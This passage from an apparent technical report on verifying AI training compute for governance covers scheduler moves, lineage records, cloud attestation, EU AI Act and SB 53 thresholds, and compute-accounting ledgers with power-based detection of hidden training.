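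The verifier can therefore require every hash of data that leaves one monitored site for the run to match a hash of data that enters another. If West receives weights that no monitored site sent, they came from outside the monitored sites, and the verifier can ask where data went if East sent it but no monitored site received it. The rule has to cover unusual transfers, such as when a learner in Google's system returns from a long failure and copies its state directly from another learner. The rule works best on a network used only for training, because answers to users' queries would leave the site without a match.

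The two devices must hash the same data, so they first have to remove the packet fields that network equipment changes in transit. To connect the traffic to the merge record, the verifier also needs to know which bytes belong to which weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call the lack of a standard mapping the central engineering problem for their network devices. Compressing the updates before sending them would add another step.

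Comparing hashes between sites can't reveal that the traffic was copied. Someone who splits the fiber between East and West can record every update while the original arrives intact. They could then continue training the stolen copy elsewhere without causing a mismatch, which would appear only if they sent weights back into the run. Encrypting the link with keys that only approved devices hold would make the recording useless, as long as none of those devices leaks its key.

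## What happens when a job is preempted, moved or repaired?

A run that stays at one site can still change chips many times. In a large data center, a program called a scheduler queues jobs, places each one on free chips with good links between them, and restarts it if something breaks. The scheduler may also move a job to other chips, change the number of chips it has, or stop it to make room for a more urgent one.

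A single scheduler job can be much shorter than a training run. *Revisiting Reliability in Large Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* describes Meta research clusters where a job can lose its chips after two hours and can last at most seven days. A 60-day run there would need at least nine jobs, so a scheduler's job number wouldn't identify the run.

### Moving a job without changing its code

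*Singularity* (Shukla, Sivathanu and colleagues, 2022) describes a Microsoft scheduler that could stop any job, move it to another cluster or region, and resume it at exactly the point where it stopped. Developers didn't have to write any code for this, and a move took tens of seconds.

Singularity put a layer of software between the GPUs and a job's processes, called workers. The number of workers stayed fixed, but the scheduler could connect them to different GPUs of the same type. To shrink a job from 16 GPUs to eight, it could put two workers on each GPU and switch between them. Sharing GPUs this way slowed the job by 2–3%, on top of the slowdown from having fewer GPUs.

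With a scheduler like this, a developer may not know how many chips a job is using, and only the cloud provider can identify the chips that trained the model. Resizing a job would not change the hashes of each worker's weights, because every worker keeps the same piece of the model. Training software that splits the weights differently when the number of chips changes needs the canonical hash described earlier. Singularity's snapshots also contained the rest of each program's memory, so a verifier would need a separate hash of the model state to compare the snapshots with checkpoints from elsewhere.

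Cloud companies move jobs to avoid leaving chips idle. Shukla and colleagues outlined three service tiers, with illustrative numbers. A standard job would get at least 70% of the speed of dedicated chips, so a job that takes 60 days on dedicated chips could take up to 86. A basic job would have no such guarantee and would often lose its chips. Current schedulers also have to account for racks whose 72 GPUs share fast links. SkyPilot's *Grace Blackwell needs a new scheduler* (October 2026) describes a product that considers those links when placing jobs, recovers from GPU failures in place, and automatically rearranges jobs to free up whole racks.

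### Thousands of interruptions in one run

A frontier run is probably less likely to lose its chips to another job, since it is often its owner's most important job, but its chips still break. Lee and colleagues report that Meta got about 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions while training its Muse Wonder models on Prometheus. At that rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 28 minutes, or about 3,060 times in 60 days.

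Meta has since raised the figure to more than 54,000 GPU-hours per interruption, partly through firmware fixes. At that rate, the same run would still be interrupted up to 2,700 times. A job on a million GPUs, the planned size of Prometheus, would stop about every three minutes if the rate per GPU stayed the same.

Meta still achieved "goodput", a measure of useful work, of more than 85% in pre-training and more than 90% in reinforcement learning. *Resilient AI*, a set of Meta slides by Rabinovitsj, defines the related "effective training time" as the share of time left after subtracting restarts and lost progress.

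Some interruptions leave the chips unchanged. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) classifies 678 interruptions of an earlier Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware caused 78% of them, and GPU memory alone caused 23%. The same machine could return to work after many of the non-hardware interruptions, such as a system crash. If the same mix applied to the 60-day run, hardware would cause about 2,400 interruptions, each of which could lead to a replacement.

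In a conventional job, all the chips must work at once. As Nebius' *Fault-tolerant training* explains, one failed machine in a 1,024-GPU cluster can leave the healthy GPUs idle and send the whole job back to its last checkpoint. Operators therefore keep spares ready. *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact On Large Training Jobs* presents a model that Meta's engineers use to choose how many spares to reserve and where. Without spares, Meta's scheduler would take back all the GPUs and restart the job, and finding chips alone could take five minutes.

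Salpekar and colleagues also tested, on about 98,000 GPUs, a way to keep most of the cluster working when a GPU fails. The system trains 10 to 20 replicas of the model, each on thousands of GPUs, and combines their proposed changes at every step. If a GPU fails, only its replica drops out. The system finds a replacement and restarts that replica, which copies the current model state from a healthy one and rejoins. This cut the stall after a failure from ten minutes to three. With a failure every 18 minutes, the rate Salpekar and colleagues expected at this scale, the share of time spent on useful training would rise from 44% to 80%.

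Some changes don't interrupt the job. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo et al., 2026) describes a system in OpenAI's and Microsoft's largest training clusters that spreads traffic over many paths and routes around failed links. Firmware also changes during runs, through updates that reach tens of thousands of machines while jobs keep running. *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back by their release* (Vashishtha, 2026) describes one such update that stopped automatically after six days because too many machines in one zone had rebooted badly, then finished nine days later.

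### Keeping a physical record up to date

A physical record that lists every chip goes out of date the first time a chip is replaced. In the key-sharing protocol by Petrie and Aarne, the operator would have to add the new chip to the declared graph, and the chip would have to exchange keys with its direct partners. The rest of the cluster could carry on. Rerouting traffic wouldn't require a change to the graph, because the graph specifies which devices may communicate, not the path between them.

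If an outside body had to approve every replacement, it could get a request every half hour, day and night. Waiting five minutes each time would add more than ten days to the 60-day run. Approval would therefore have to be automatic, and the body would need to know in advance which chips to accept.

The verifier could instead tolerate some mismatches, for example by accepting a record if 99% of the chips match. On a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the verifier then wouldn't know where 1,000 of the declared chips are. A secret run on those chips could reach the draft treaty's limit in six days.

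Registering the spares before the run starts is a better compromise. The physical unit becomes a pool of, say, 100,000 working chips and 2,000 spares, any of which can replace any other. The capacity bound rises by only 2%, and the operator needs approval only when a chip enters or leaves the pool. But the verifier no longer knows exactly which chips were training at a given moment.

The pool must also include broken chips. A cluster interrupted every 28 minutes has about 51 interruptions a day. If each one sent an eight-GPU server away for a day of repairs, about 400 GPUs would be missing at any time. If those GPUs were actually working H100s, they could perform 4 × 10^24 FLOP elsewhere in 60 days. The verifier should keep counting chips reported as broken until an inspector has confirmed that they can't run.

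The verifier would similarly have to allow for firmware updates. During an update like the one Vashishtha describes, it would have to accept both the old and new versions for about two weeks, then stop accepting the old one. Banning updates during a run would be a mistake, since some fix security holes or, as at Meta, make the cluster more reliable.

### Carrying a logical record across a stop

A logical record doesn't need a list of chips. Before a planned stop, the old chips would sign a statement containing the hash of the full model state, the step number and the compute total. The new chips would then sign a statement that they had loaded a state with the same hash.

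Saving that state takes care because thousands of machines write their parts separately. *Why Atomicity Matters to AI/ML Infrastructure* (2026) sketches a protocol in which each component saves its part and sends a hash of it to a coordinator. The coordinator declares the checkpoint stable only if every component replies in time. The protocol is meant for reliability, but if the components signed their replies, a verifier could use them as evidence.

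Many recoveries don't use saved checkpoints, however. In the replica system, GPUs normally write to permanent storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes, which is longer than the average gap between interruptions on 100,000 Prometheus GPUs. A returning replica gets its state from a healthy one, whose GPUs copy it into CPU memory. The returning GPUs fetch it from there without competing with the training traffic. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* notes that Google DeepMind described a similar strategy for Gemini. The logical record has to include these transfers, because a verifier who monitored only the traffic between GPUs could miss a complete copy of the model leaving through CPU memory.

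Failures also change which data the model sees at each step. Salpekar and colleagues' system never skips a batch or trains on it twice, so a replica that drops out resumes later from its old position in the data. To repeat a step, a verifier needs to know which replicas took part and which batches they used. If the developer committed to the exact order of the data before the run, even an honest run would not match that commitment after a failure. The system already saves every GPU's position in the data at each step, and a developer could add hashes of the saved files to the record.

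The travelling compute log would also need to change, because a chip adds an entry each time it restarts. Suppose a run has 16 replicas of 6,250 GPUs each, and each of 3,060 failures makes every GPU in one replica start a new entry. The log would grow to about 19 million entries, or more than 500 MB. The messages that replicas exchange in Meta's system are only about 200–500 MB, so the log could be larger than the messages. Chips that restart within the same job should therefore keep their old entries, and only replacement chips should start new ones. This is safe because the restarted chips' memory holds nothing from other jobs.

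### Rollbacks and discarded work

Suppose a run saves a checkpoint at step 1,000, reaches step 1,060 and crashes. It goes back to step 1,000 and computes the next 60 steps again, perhaps with slightly different results. The record now contains two versions of each of those steps. If the verifier accepts only one version, a genuine crash looks like tampering. But if developers may delete the first version, they can also delete work they want to hide.

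The solution is to keep the abandoned steps as a branch ending at step 1,060 and label them as discarded. The final model then descends from the second version, and the compute from the first is still recorded for rules that count executed work.

Hardware errors can force longer rollbacks. In one case that Salpekar and colleagues describe, 32 neighboring weights in a model with 2 trillion weights jumped by more than 10 million. Engineers found the faulty server by tracing those weights to the machine that had held them. The developer would need the same map from weights to machines to show a verifier that such an error wasn't tampering, so even a logical record is more useful with some information about the hardware.

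### Two copies from one checkpoint

A signature on a checkpoint doesn't limit how many times somebody can load it. Suppose the operator of model J from the earlier example resumes the day-20 checkpoint on cluster B, as declared, and also on a secret cluster, C. Both copies start from a valid checkpoint with a correct total of 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If the operator reports only the copy on B, every statement in J's record is still true.

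A hash can't prevent someone from copying a checkpoint and resuming training from it twice, because the copy has the same hash as the original. Checkpoints are especially easy to copy when they are kept in ordinary storage, outside the protected hardware. Encryption would help if only approved chips could get the key. An outside register could release the key separately for each resumption and log each request. Two requests for the same checkpoint would then indicate a possible fork. The developer could declare a second branch or explain that a restart had failed.

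The register would also have to record which checkpoint is the latest. Otherwise an operator could train to step 2,000, present the genuine signed checkpoint from step 1,000, and continue as if the later steps had never happened. The scheme also fails if an unencrypted copy of the model state leaves the protected hardware even once, for example during a transfer between replicas.

### The cloud provider as an attester

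When a developer rents chips, the cloud provider could sign part of the record. The provider's scheduler tracks when it assigns specific chips to a customer, takes them back or moves the job. A developer using a system like Singularity lacks this information.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, examined what else providers can tell without reading a customer's code or data:

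| Information | Do providers have it? | Use to a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Type of hardware and hours rented | Yes, for billing | Upper limit on compute |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Type of work, rough compute estimate |
| Activity of each chip and its memory | Some collect it | More precise versions of both |
| Code, data and training settings | No, by design | Details of the model and its training |

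Large-scale training looks different from most other workloads. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular communication patterns inside the cluster and little traffic to the outside. In six interviews, cloud providers said they often already collected this kind of information to improve their services.

Software can learn to recognize such patterns. Classifiers trained on a public dataset of more than 3,000 workloads distinguished ten model architectures with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues caution that researchers mostly ran these workloads themselves, on a narrow range of hardware, and that a 5% error rate could be far too high if each error meant a false report to a regulator. Customers could also disguise their training, though this would usually make it less efficient.

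A provider's compute estimates, like the capacity bound, don't show which model the chips trained. But the provider could confirm that a job moved from cluster A to cluster B if its own scheduler moved it. If the customer instead copied the checkpoint and started a new job on B, the provider would see only two rentals.

The provider may also have an interest in the outcome. Meta owns Prometheus and trains models on it, so no outside provider can vouch for a run there. Heim and colleagues include internal providers in their proposal, but when a company signs its own scheduler logs, the evidence still comes from the party being inspected.

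A run is harder to detect when it uses several clouds. Heim and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward for one provider to detect a run spread over its own data centers. When the sites belong to different companies, no company has all the data. If clusters A and B had different owners, each owner would see J use 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is under the 10^24 limit.

Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that providers measure the rate of computation as well as the total. Each cluster is fast enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in about 23 days, so a rule that flagged this rate would catch both rentals even though neither reached the limit. It would also flag many customers who were doing nothing wrong.

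They also argue that evasion is harder than it looks if the threshold is just above the compute used for current models. The next generation usually needs about ten times as much compute, so a developer would have to split the work among more than ten providers, and few companies have enough chips. This argument doesn't apply to a limit as low as the draft treaty's, which J exceeded with two rentals of 1,000 GPUs.

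Providers could detect a job moving between them by comparing their records of data transfers. They already meter data going in and out, and a full checkpoint is large enough to notice. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, it would take up about 5.7 TB at 14 bytes per weight, which is typical when the optimizer's values are included. One provider would see several terabytes leave as a job ended, and another would see a similar amount arrive as a job began. Heim and colleagues suggest a system for exchanging such information privately, though it would have to respect trade secrets and antitrust law. It would also depend on reliable identity checks, because a developer could rent from each provider under a different company's name.

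## Would either unit notice one run declared as several jobs?

A developer can also divide a run without moving it, by stopping at a checkpoint, declaring the job finished, and declaring the next stretch of training as a new job. To total the run's compute correctly, the verifier needs a rule for which jobs belong together and a record that shows the links between them.

### Four ordinary ways to divide the work

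Suppose a company builds a model in four jobs:

| Declared job | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Pre-training on general text | 7 × 10^24 |
| Further training on code and long documents | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning: generating samples | 2 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning: updating the weights | 0.6 × 10^24 |
| Total | 1.11 × 10^25 |

Each job is below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the total is above it.

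The further training starts from the weights that pre-training produced. The lineage record shows this connection because the second job's starting hash matches the first job's final hash. A rule that adds up all jobs connected by shared weights would give 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP for the two. The physical record can't show the connection, even if both jobs ran on one cluster. However, the capacity bound has the advantage that it doesn't depend on how the developer labels the work. Splitting a run can't lower the bound as long as the verifier sums from the chips' first day without restarting for each new job.

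In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts at a task, software scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Developers can generate the attempts on different chips from those that update the weights. In the physical record, the generating chips would look much like chips that serve users, except that new weights keep arriving. The lineage record includes the weight updates but not the generation of attempts, because generating them changes no weights.

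The missing part can be most of the compute. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per weight, and training on it takes about six. If the developer keeps one sample in ten, as in the example, generation takes 20 FLOP per weight for every token the model trains on, or 77% of the total. A rule that follows only weights would count only 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP for the finished model, just under the EU threshold. The rule also has to count the generation of training data to reach the true total.

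Some developers train several copies of a model in parallel and merge them. The physical record may show groups of chips that never communicated. The lineage record connects the copies if it lists all the parents of each merge. The rule should then count each stretch of training in the merged model's ancestry once, as in the earlier branching example.

The hardest case is distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's outputs. Suppose the company uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP to generate text with the finished model, then uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train a smaller student on that text. The physical record shows two groups of chips and some text files. The student starts from random weights, so a lineage record based on weights shows two unrelated models. A rule that linked them would have to require the developer to name the model that produced the data, and would have to specify how much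 of that model's compute counts toward the student's total.

### A fresh start or a named predecessor

Lineage joins jobs reliably only if the developer can't leave out the link. A verifier could therefore require every job to begin in one of two ways:

- **A fresh start.** The developer proves that a known program generated the starting weights from a short random seed, as Shavit suggests.
- **A named predecessor.** The developer identifies an earlier declared model state with the same hash, and the new job takes over its compute total.

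Suppose the company splits its pre-training into ten jobs. The second job starts from partly trained weights. A short seed has no realistic chance of generating those billions of weights, so the company can't claim a fresh start. It has to name the first job and carry over its total. The same applies to every later job, and the tenth ends with the total that a single job would have had. If the weights came from a job that the company never declared, the company has no valid predecessor to name, and the verifier can reject the new job without knowing where the weights came from.

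The rule has to cover every set of weights the job uses, including those it doesn't change. Developers often fine-tune a model by freezing its weights and training a small add-on, called an adapter. The adapter's weights are newly initialized, but the adapter is useless without the frozen model, so the compute used to train that model belongs in the total. If a new model reuses a few layers of an old one, the old model's compute belongs in the total too. A verifier can catch reused weights by regenerating all the starting weights from the seed, which takes far less compute than training.

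A developer might change the weights' hash between jobs without any training, for example by rounding the weights to a lower precision or adding layers. The record should list each such change as an event with a parent and a child, and the verifier should repeat the change to check it. Otherwise an honest developer couldn't name a predecessor for the altered weights.

Models that predate the rule, or come from developers it doesn't cover, have no records. Banning them would prevent a lot of ordinary work with openly published models. The verifier could instead register each model's hash with a deliberately high estimate of its training compute, which a developer could lower by providing evidence.

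No existing design enforces the whole rule. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe pre-training as the root of trust for every model developers later derive from it. To enforce the whole rule, their design would also need the seed check and an extension to reinforcement learning, the stage at which the example crosses the threshold.

### When the connection runs through data

The student in the example can pass the fresh-start test without the developer lying, because its weights did start as random numbers and everything it inherited from the teacher arrived as text. Requiring the developer to name the source of each dataset would help if the developer answers honestly, but text carries no reliable trace of the model that wrote it. A false answer about data is therefore harder to expose than one about weights.

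Petrie and Aarne worry that a developer could declare consecutive parts of one large run as unrelated runs. Their travelling compute log would connect the parts if the checkpoints kept their certificates. For data that arrives without a certificate, their protocol relies on audits or delays.

Suppose an auditor traces 1,000 random passages from a 62 TB dataset, about the size of Llama 3.1 405B's training set, to check that people wrote them. If all of them have human sources, the auditor can be 99% confident that less than 0.46% of the data, or about 285 GB, lacks a human source. A model of Llama's size would need about 6 × 10^22 FLOP to write that much text, or 100 times as much if the developer kept only one sample in 100. The audit therefore puts a useful limit on the compute a developer could hide by generating training data, provided the auditor can recognize false sources. It doesn't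 limit the compute used to train the model that wrote the text.

Honest developers use a lot of synthetic data, which would fail a test for human authorship. They need another way to pass, such as a certificate that names the model that generated the data and states how much compute it used.

The alternative is to delay outside data. The guarantee processor would accept a file only if its hash had been shown to an auditor or recorded on a public blockchain at least a set time earlier, so nobody would have to read the data. Petrie and Aarne consider a system that stops every workload at 10^26 FLOP and delays outside data for three months. They calculate that reaching 10^27 FLOP in sequence would take ten restarts and at least 30 months.

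That is one restart too many. Ten segments of 10^26 FLOP have nine gaps between them, so the waiting takes 27 months. In general, n segments with a delay of d and a training time of t each take

(n − 1) × d + n × t.

The total reaches 30 months only if each segment takes about nine days or longer. The table assumes 100,000 H100s running at half their peak 16-bit speed, which need 23 days per segment.

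| Total FLOP | Segments | Waiting | Total time | Time without delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | 2 | 3 months | 4.5 months | 1.5 months |
| 5 × 10^26 | 5 | 12 months | 16 months | 4 months |
| 10^27 | 10 | 27 months | 35 months | 8 months |

The last row would take about 28 months on a million H100s. Petrie and Aarne's figure is therefore roughly right, but it isn't a true minimum.

The delay strongly deters a tenfold violation but only weakly deters a twofold one, because it adds only three months. It also slows each model without reducing the cluster's total output, because the chips can do other jobs in the meantime. A regulator who only wants to slow the largest models might accept this, but one who needs an accurate total can't, because a delay doesn't reveal hidden compute.

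For runs that exchange data in parallel, Petrie and Aarne suggest that a delay of a few seconds might be enough. That would hinder training that synchronizes at every step, but the low-communication methods described earlier can go 500 steps between exchanges, or about 52 minutes at Llama's pace. Even if training paused for the delay, ten seconds would add only 0.3% to the time between exchanges. A useful delay would probably have to be at least an hour, which is too long for the guarantee processor to provide just by holding the data in a small buffer.

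Delays disrupt some data links more than others. Reinforcement learning usually works best with samples from a recent version of the model, so waiting three months for each batch would make it impractical. Distillation can use a single dataset that the teacher model generated long ago, so it would have to wait only once.

### How the law joins compute

The EU's AI Act counts cumulative compute, so dividing a run into several jobs shouldn't change the result. According to the Act's recitals, the count includes all "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

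The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also define a model as starting with its large pre-training run. Everything the same provider later does to it, or pays someone else to do, belongs to the same model. The Commission explicitly rejects treating stages of development as separate models. It expects providers to estimate the total compute, including later stages, before pre-training begins and to keep checking it afterwards. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it.

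In the example, the company would have to report 1.11 × 10^25 FLOP, because the reinforcement learning samples count as private synthetic data. For the student, the company would count the 5 × 10^24 FLOP used to train the student and generate its data, but could leave out the teacher's training. If the company had first published the teacher's text, it could also leave out the compute used to generate that text. The European Commission's reason for this exemption is that public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data.

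If another company modifies the model, it becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change is significant. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers should become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and that even then they only have to document their own changes.

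This rule assigns responsibility but leaves a gap in the compute total. Suppose a second, independent company had done the reinforcement learning in the example. Its 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP is 31% of the 8.5 × 10^24 that came before, so it probably wouldn't become a provider. The original company's model would be below the threshold. The finished weights would be the same and would still have taken 1.11 × 10^25 FLOP to train, but neither company would clearly have to report that total. A lineage record would still show the total, because the hashes would match regardless of who owns the chips.

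The one-third test may also miss important changes. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes institutions that quickly and materially changed a model's capabilities by fine-tuning it with modest datasets and far less than a third of the original compute. However, the test is only indicative, and the Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds.

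California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has a higher threshold of 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. Stages that share weights therefore count together, even if the developer declares them separately. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data or distillation, so it is less clear whether generating samples on other chips counts. Someone could argue that generation is part of reinforcement learning, but this is harder to argue when a student model trains on a finished dataset.

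The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 but appears not to have changed its compute rules. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, lists changes to deadlines, prohibited uses and product rules, but none to the thresholds. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10^25 figure, but that it hadn't committed to doing so. Dozens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

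The Commission has been able to fine providers under these rules since August 2, 2026. Its guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the law means. General-purpose models still have no official technical standard. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, the Commission hadn't yet asked for one. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether lawmakers should update SB 53's definition of a frontier model.

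### Joining too much

A rule that follows every link between models would soon join most of a company's models into one run, because developers use older models to write training data, filter documents and score answers. A new model may therefore depend on all of its predecessors even if it shares no weights with them.

Suppose a company trains three models, using 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and each model after the first learns partly from text that the previous one wrote. If the whole ancestry counts, the largest model's total is 1.11 × 10^26 FLOP, only 11% more than its own training. But if the company then trains a small model with 10^22 FLOP and includes a few pages written by the largest one, the small model's total also becomes 1.11 × 10^26, about 11,000 times its own compute. Joining runs this broadly therefore barely changes the totals of frontier models but makes those of small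 models meaningless. If the rule triggered safety tests or a ban, a company could need permission to train even a small model such as a spelling checker.

A compute total should also follow links only backwards, so that it includes a model's ancestors but not its siblings. Suppose a company fine-tunes one base model into 25 versions. The base took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and each version took another 10^23. Following each version's links backwards gives 8.1 × 10^24. Adding up everything connected to the base gives 1.05 × 10^25, which exceeds the EU threshold even though no single model benefited from that much training. The smaller figure fits the Commission's general rule, which is to count compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, because one version's fine-tuning contributes nothing to the others. The Commission's broad definition of a model could still suggest the larger figure, because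 it treats a provider's later work as part of the same model.

That still leaves the question of which ancestors to count. Here is how three possible rules would treat the earlier examples:

| What the rule counts | Four-job model | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Training connected by shared weights | 9.1 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 |
| The same, plus generating private training data | 1.11 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 |
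| Everything that could have influenced the model | 1.11 × 10^25 | 1.61 × 10^25 |

The first rule is the easiest to verify but misses most of the compute in sample-heavy reinforcement learning. The middle one is close to the EU's approach and seems the best default for a law about how much compute a developer put into a model, because it counts the compute used to produce the student's data without also counting all the compute that went into the teacher. The last resembles Petrie and Aarne's log.

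It would be a poor rule for a treaty meant to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, because a student can inherit much of what its teacher learned. The treaty could add the teacher's training to the student's when the teacher's outputs make up more than, say, a tenth of the student's data. This would exempt a small model trained on only a few pages of the teacher's output. Any percentage would be somewhat arbitrary, though, and a small, well-chosen dataset can have a large effect.

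A time limit would be simpler but would work badly for weights. Trained weights keep what they have learned, so a rule that ignored ancestors more than two years old would let a company reuse an old model without counting the compute used to train it. A time limit is easier to justify for data, because the origin of old text gets harder to trace and older models account for a shrinking share of frontier developers' compute.

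Whichever cut-off lawmakers choose, the record should keep every declared link, including those the current rule doesn't count. If the rule changes, a verifier can recalculate the totals only from links that were recorded.

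## Can the record of jobs be checked against the record of chips?

Even a perfect lineage record can't reveal a model that its developer never declared. To look for undeclared models, a verifier can use compute accounting, which means checking whether the declared jobs account for all the hours the known chips ran.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues write that a verifier has to look for undeclared work in known data centers, check that the declared jobs ran as declared, and check that there are no hidden data centers. Compute accounting covers only the first of these tasks, and it fails if either of the other two does. For example, a developer could hide a secret job by exaggerating the size of a declared one. A developer could also exceed a limit overall by staying just under it in known data centers and again in hidden ones. Baker and colleagues suggest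 leaving a margin for this, for example by applying half the limit to each.

### Making the certificates add up

In one version of compute accounting, trusted software on the chips signs a certificate for each job, stating how the job produced its result and how much compute it used, for example in GPU-hours. A developer could try to hide a job by deleting its certificate. But if the verifier knows from other evidence how many chips there are and how long they ran, the remaining certificates will add up to less than that total. Scher and Thiergart describe the same argument for a data center that keeps a register of its chips' activities. The verifier checks the register, and the data center then has to show that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a violation.

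Chip-hours are fairly easy to count, since an electricity meter on each server can show when it was running. The harder problem is stopping a developer from filling the gap with work that never happened. Baker and colleagues consider three ways to do this:

- **Claiming the same job several times.** The verifier can search for identical or nearly identical jobs and require them to be rare, because an efficient operator would normally save a result and reuse it.
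- **Padding the code.** The developer submits a program with useless calculations and never runs them. A compiler or an AI model could look for such code, but this seems the hardest trick to counter.
- **Declaring predictable inference.** If the developer can guess a model's answers cheaply, it can claim the full cost of running the model. The verifier can ask for intermediate results as well as answers.

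Some duplication is genuine, such as the forward passes that training software repeats to save memory. Baker and colleagues would let the developer claim an agreed number of executed operations for each operation that the model and data require. A one-to-one ratio is safest for the verifier, but it would force developers to stop recomputing, which would make training substantially less efficient.

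### A worked ledger

Suppose an operator has 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, and the verifier examines a 90-day period. The chips provide 50,000 × 90 × 24 = 108 million chip-hours. The operator declares a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and says the chips averaged 40% of their peak speed. At that rate, each chip performs 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP per hour, so the run needed 83.3 million chip-hours.

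| Entry | Chip-hours (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 108.0 | 100% |
| Declared training run | 83.3 | 77.2% |
| Declared inference | 15.0 | 13.9% |
| Idle or failed | 5.0 | 4.6% |
| Unexplained | 4.7 | 4.3% |

Suppose a rule forbids undeclared training runs above 10^25 FLOP. The unexplained hours could hold a run of about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% of peak speed, which is within the limit, or 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP at full speed, which exceeds it. A run filling those hours would reach the limit at about 60% of peak. Baker and colleagues say training commonly runs at around 50%, so the operator seems to pass.

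However, this calculation accepts the operator's own figure for the declared run. If that run was more efficient than the operator admits, it finished in fewer chip-hours and left more for something else. The declared run and the unexplained hours together take up 88 million chip-hours. If all training runs at a fraction u of peak speed, the compute that could be hidden is

88 million × 3,600 × 10^15 × u − 1.2 × 10^26.

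| Training speed (share of peak) | Unexplained chip-hours (millions) | Largest hidden run |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.7 | 6.7 × 10^24 |
| 41% | 6.7 | 9.9 × 10^24 |
| 45% | 13.9 | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| 50% | 21.3 | 3.8 × 10^25 |

The hidden run exceeds the limit once u passes 41%. An error of just over one percentage point in the declared run's speed, which the operator supplies, is therefore enough to change the verdict.

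One method Baker and colleagues propose is for a cautious verifier to assume that the declared run was as efficient as such runs can be in practice. An honest operator who achieved only 40% would then have 21.3 million chip-hours to explain. They suggest helping operators reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps with compensation. The verifier could also estimate the number of operations from power use, or check whether each chip's power use and traffic over time fit the declared job.

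Estimating executed operations brings back the problem of recomputation. If the declared run repeated every forward pass, its chips executed 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP to do 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP of required work. A verifier who assumed no recomputation would find 4 × 10^25 FLOP unexplained, four times the limit. If the verifier assumed recomputation that never took place, the operator could hide the same amount of other computation.

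The accuracy the verifier needs also depends on the size of the cluster. At 40% of peak, these 50,000 chips can perform about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, so a 10^25 FLOP run is 6.4% of their output. The same run would be 0.3% of the output of a million chips. Under the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, the verifier would need a ledger accurate to 0.6% even for the smaller cluster. Compute accounting therefore works best with a high limit and a cluster that isn't much bigger than the limit requires.

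A result this close to the limit shouldn't count as proof of cheating. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site more closely, and demand a pause only in extreme cases.

### Checking the hours labeled inference and idle

The ledger is also reliable only if its hours are labeled correctly. If 2.3 million of the 15 million inference hours (15%) were really training, the largest hidden run could reach 10^25 FLOP at 40% of peak. If all of them were, they alone could supply 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Hours labeled idle could also hide a run.

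Electrical measurements can catch some false labels. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes an experiment with a Rogowski coil, a sensor that goes around a wire and measures its current. The researchers recorded 23.4 hours of a GPU's supply current during idling, inference and training. They fitted a detector only to the permitted work, so it needed no examples of cheating. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. When the GPU alternated between inference and hidden training, the detector caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

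The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a reliable rate, but if that rate held, the 20 million inference and idle hours in the ledger would produce more than two million false alarms. A verifier would have to either investigate only a sample or look for longer-lasting patterns.

The reference recording is another weak point. If it leaves out some permitted work, the detector raises constant alarms, so the mistake is obvious. But if the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier makes the recording, the detector can learn to treat training as normal and raise no alarm. The verifier therefore has to control what runs during the recording.

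Power data also can't confirm that the declared work took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines an operator who controls the number formats, the clock speeds and the values in the calculations, all of which affect how much power an operation takes. The paper assumes that the declared computation ran and leaves confirming this to other methods, such as repeating the work.

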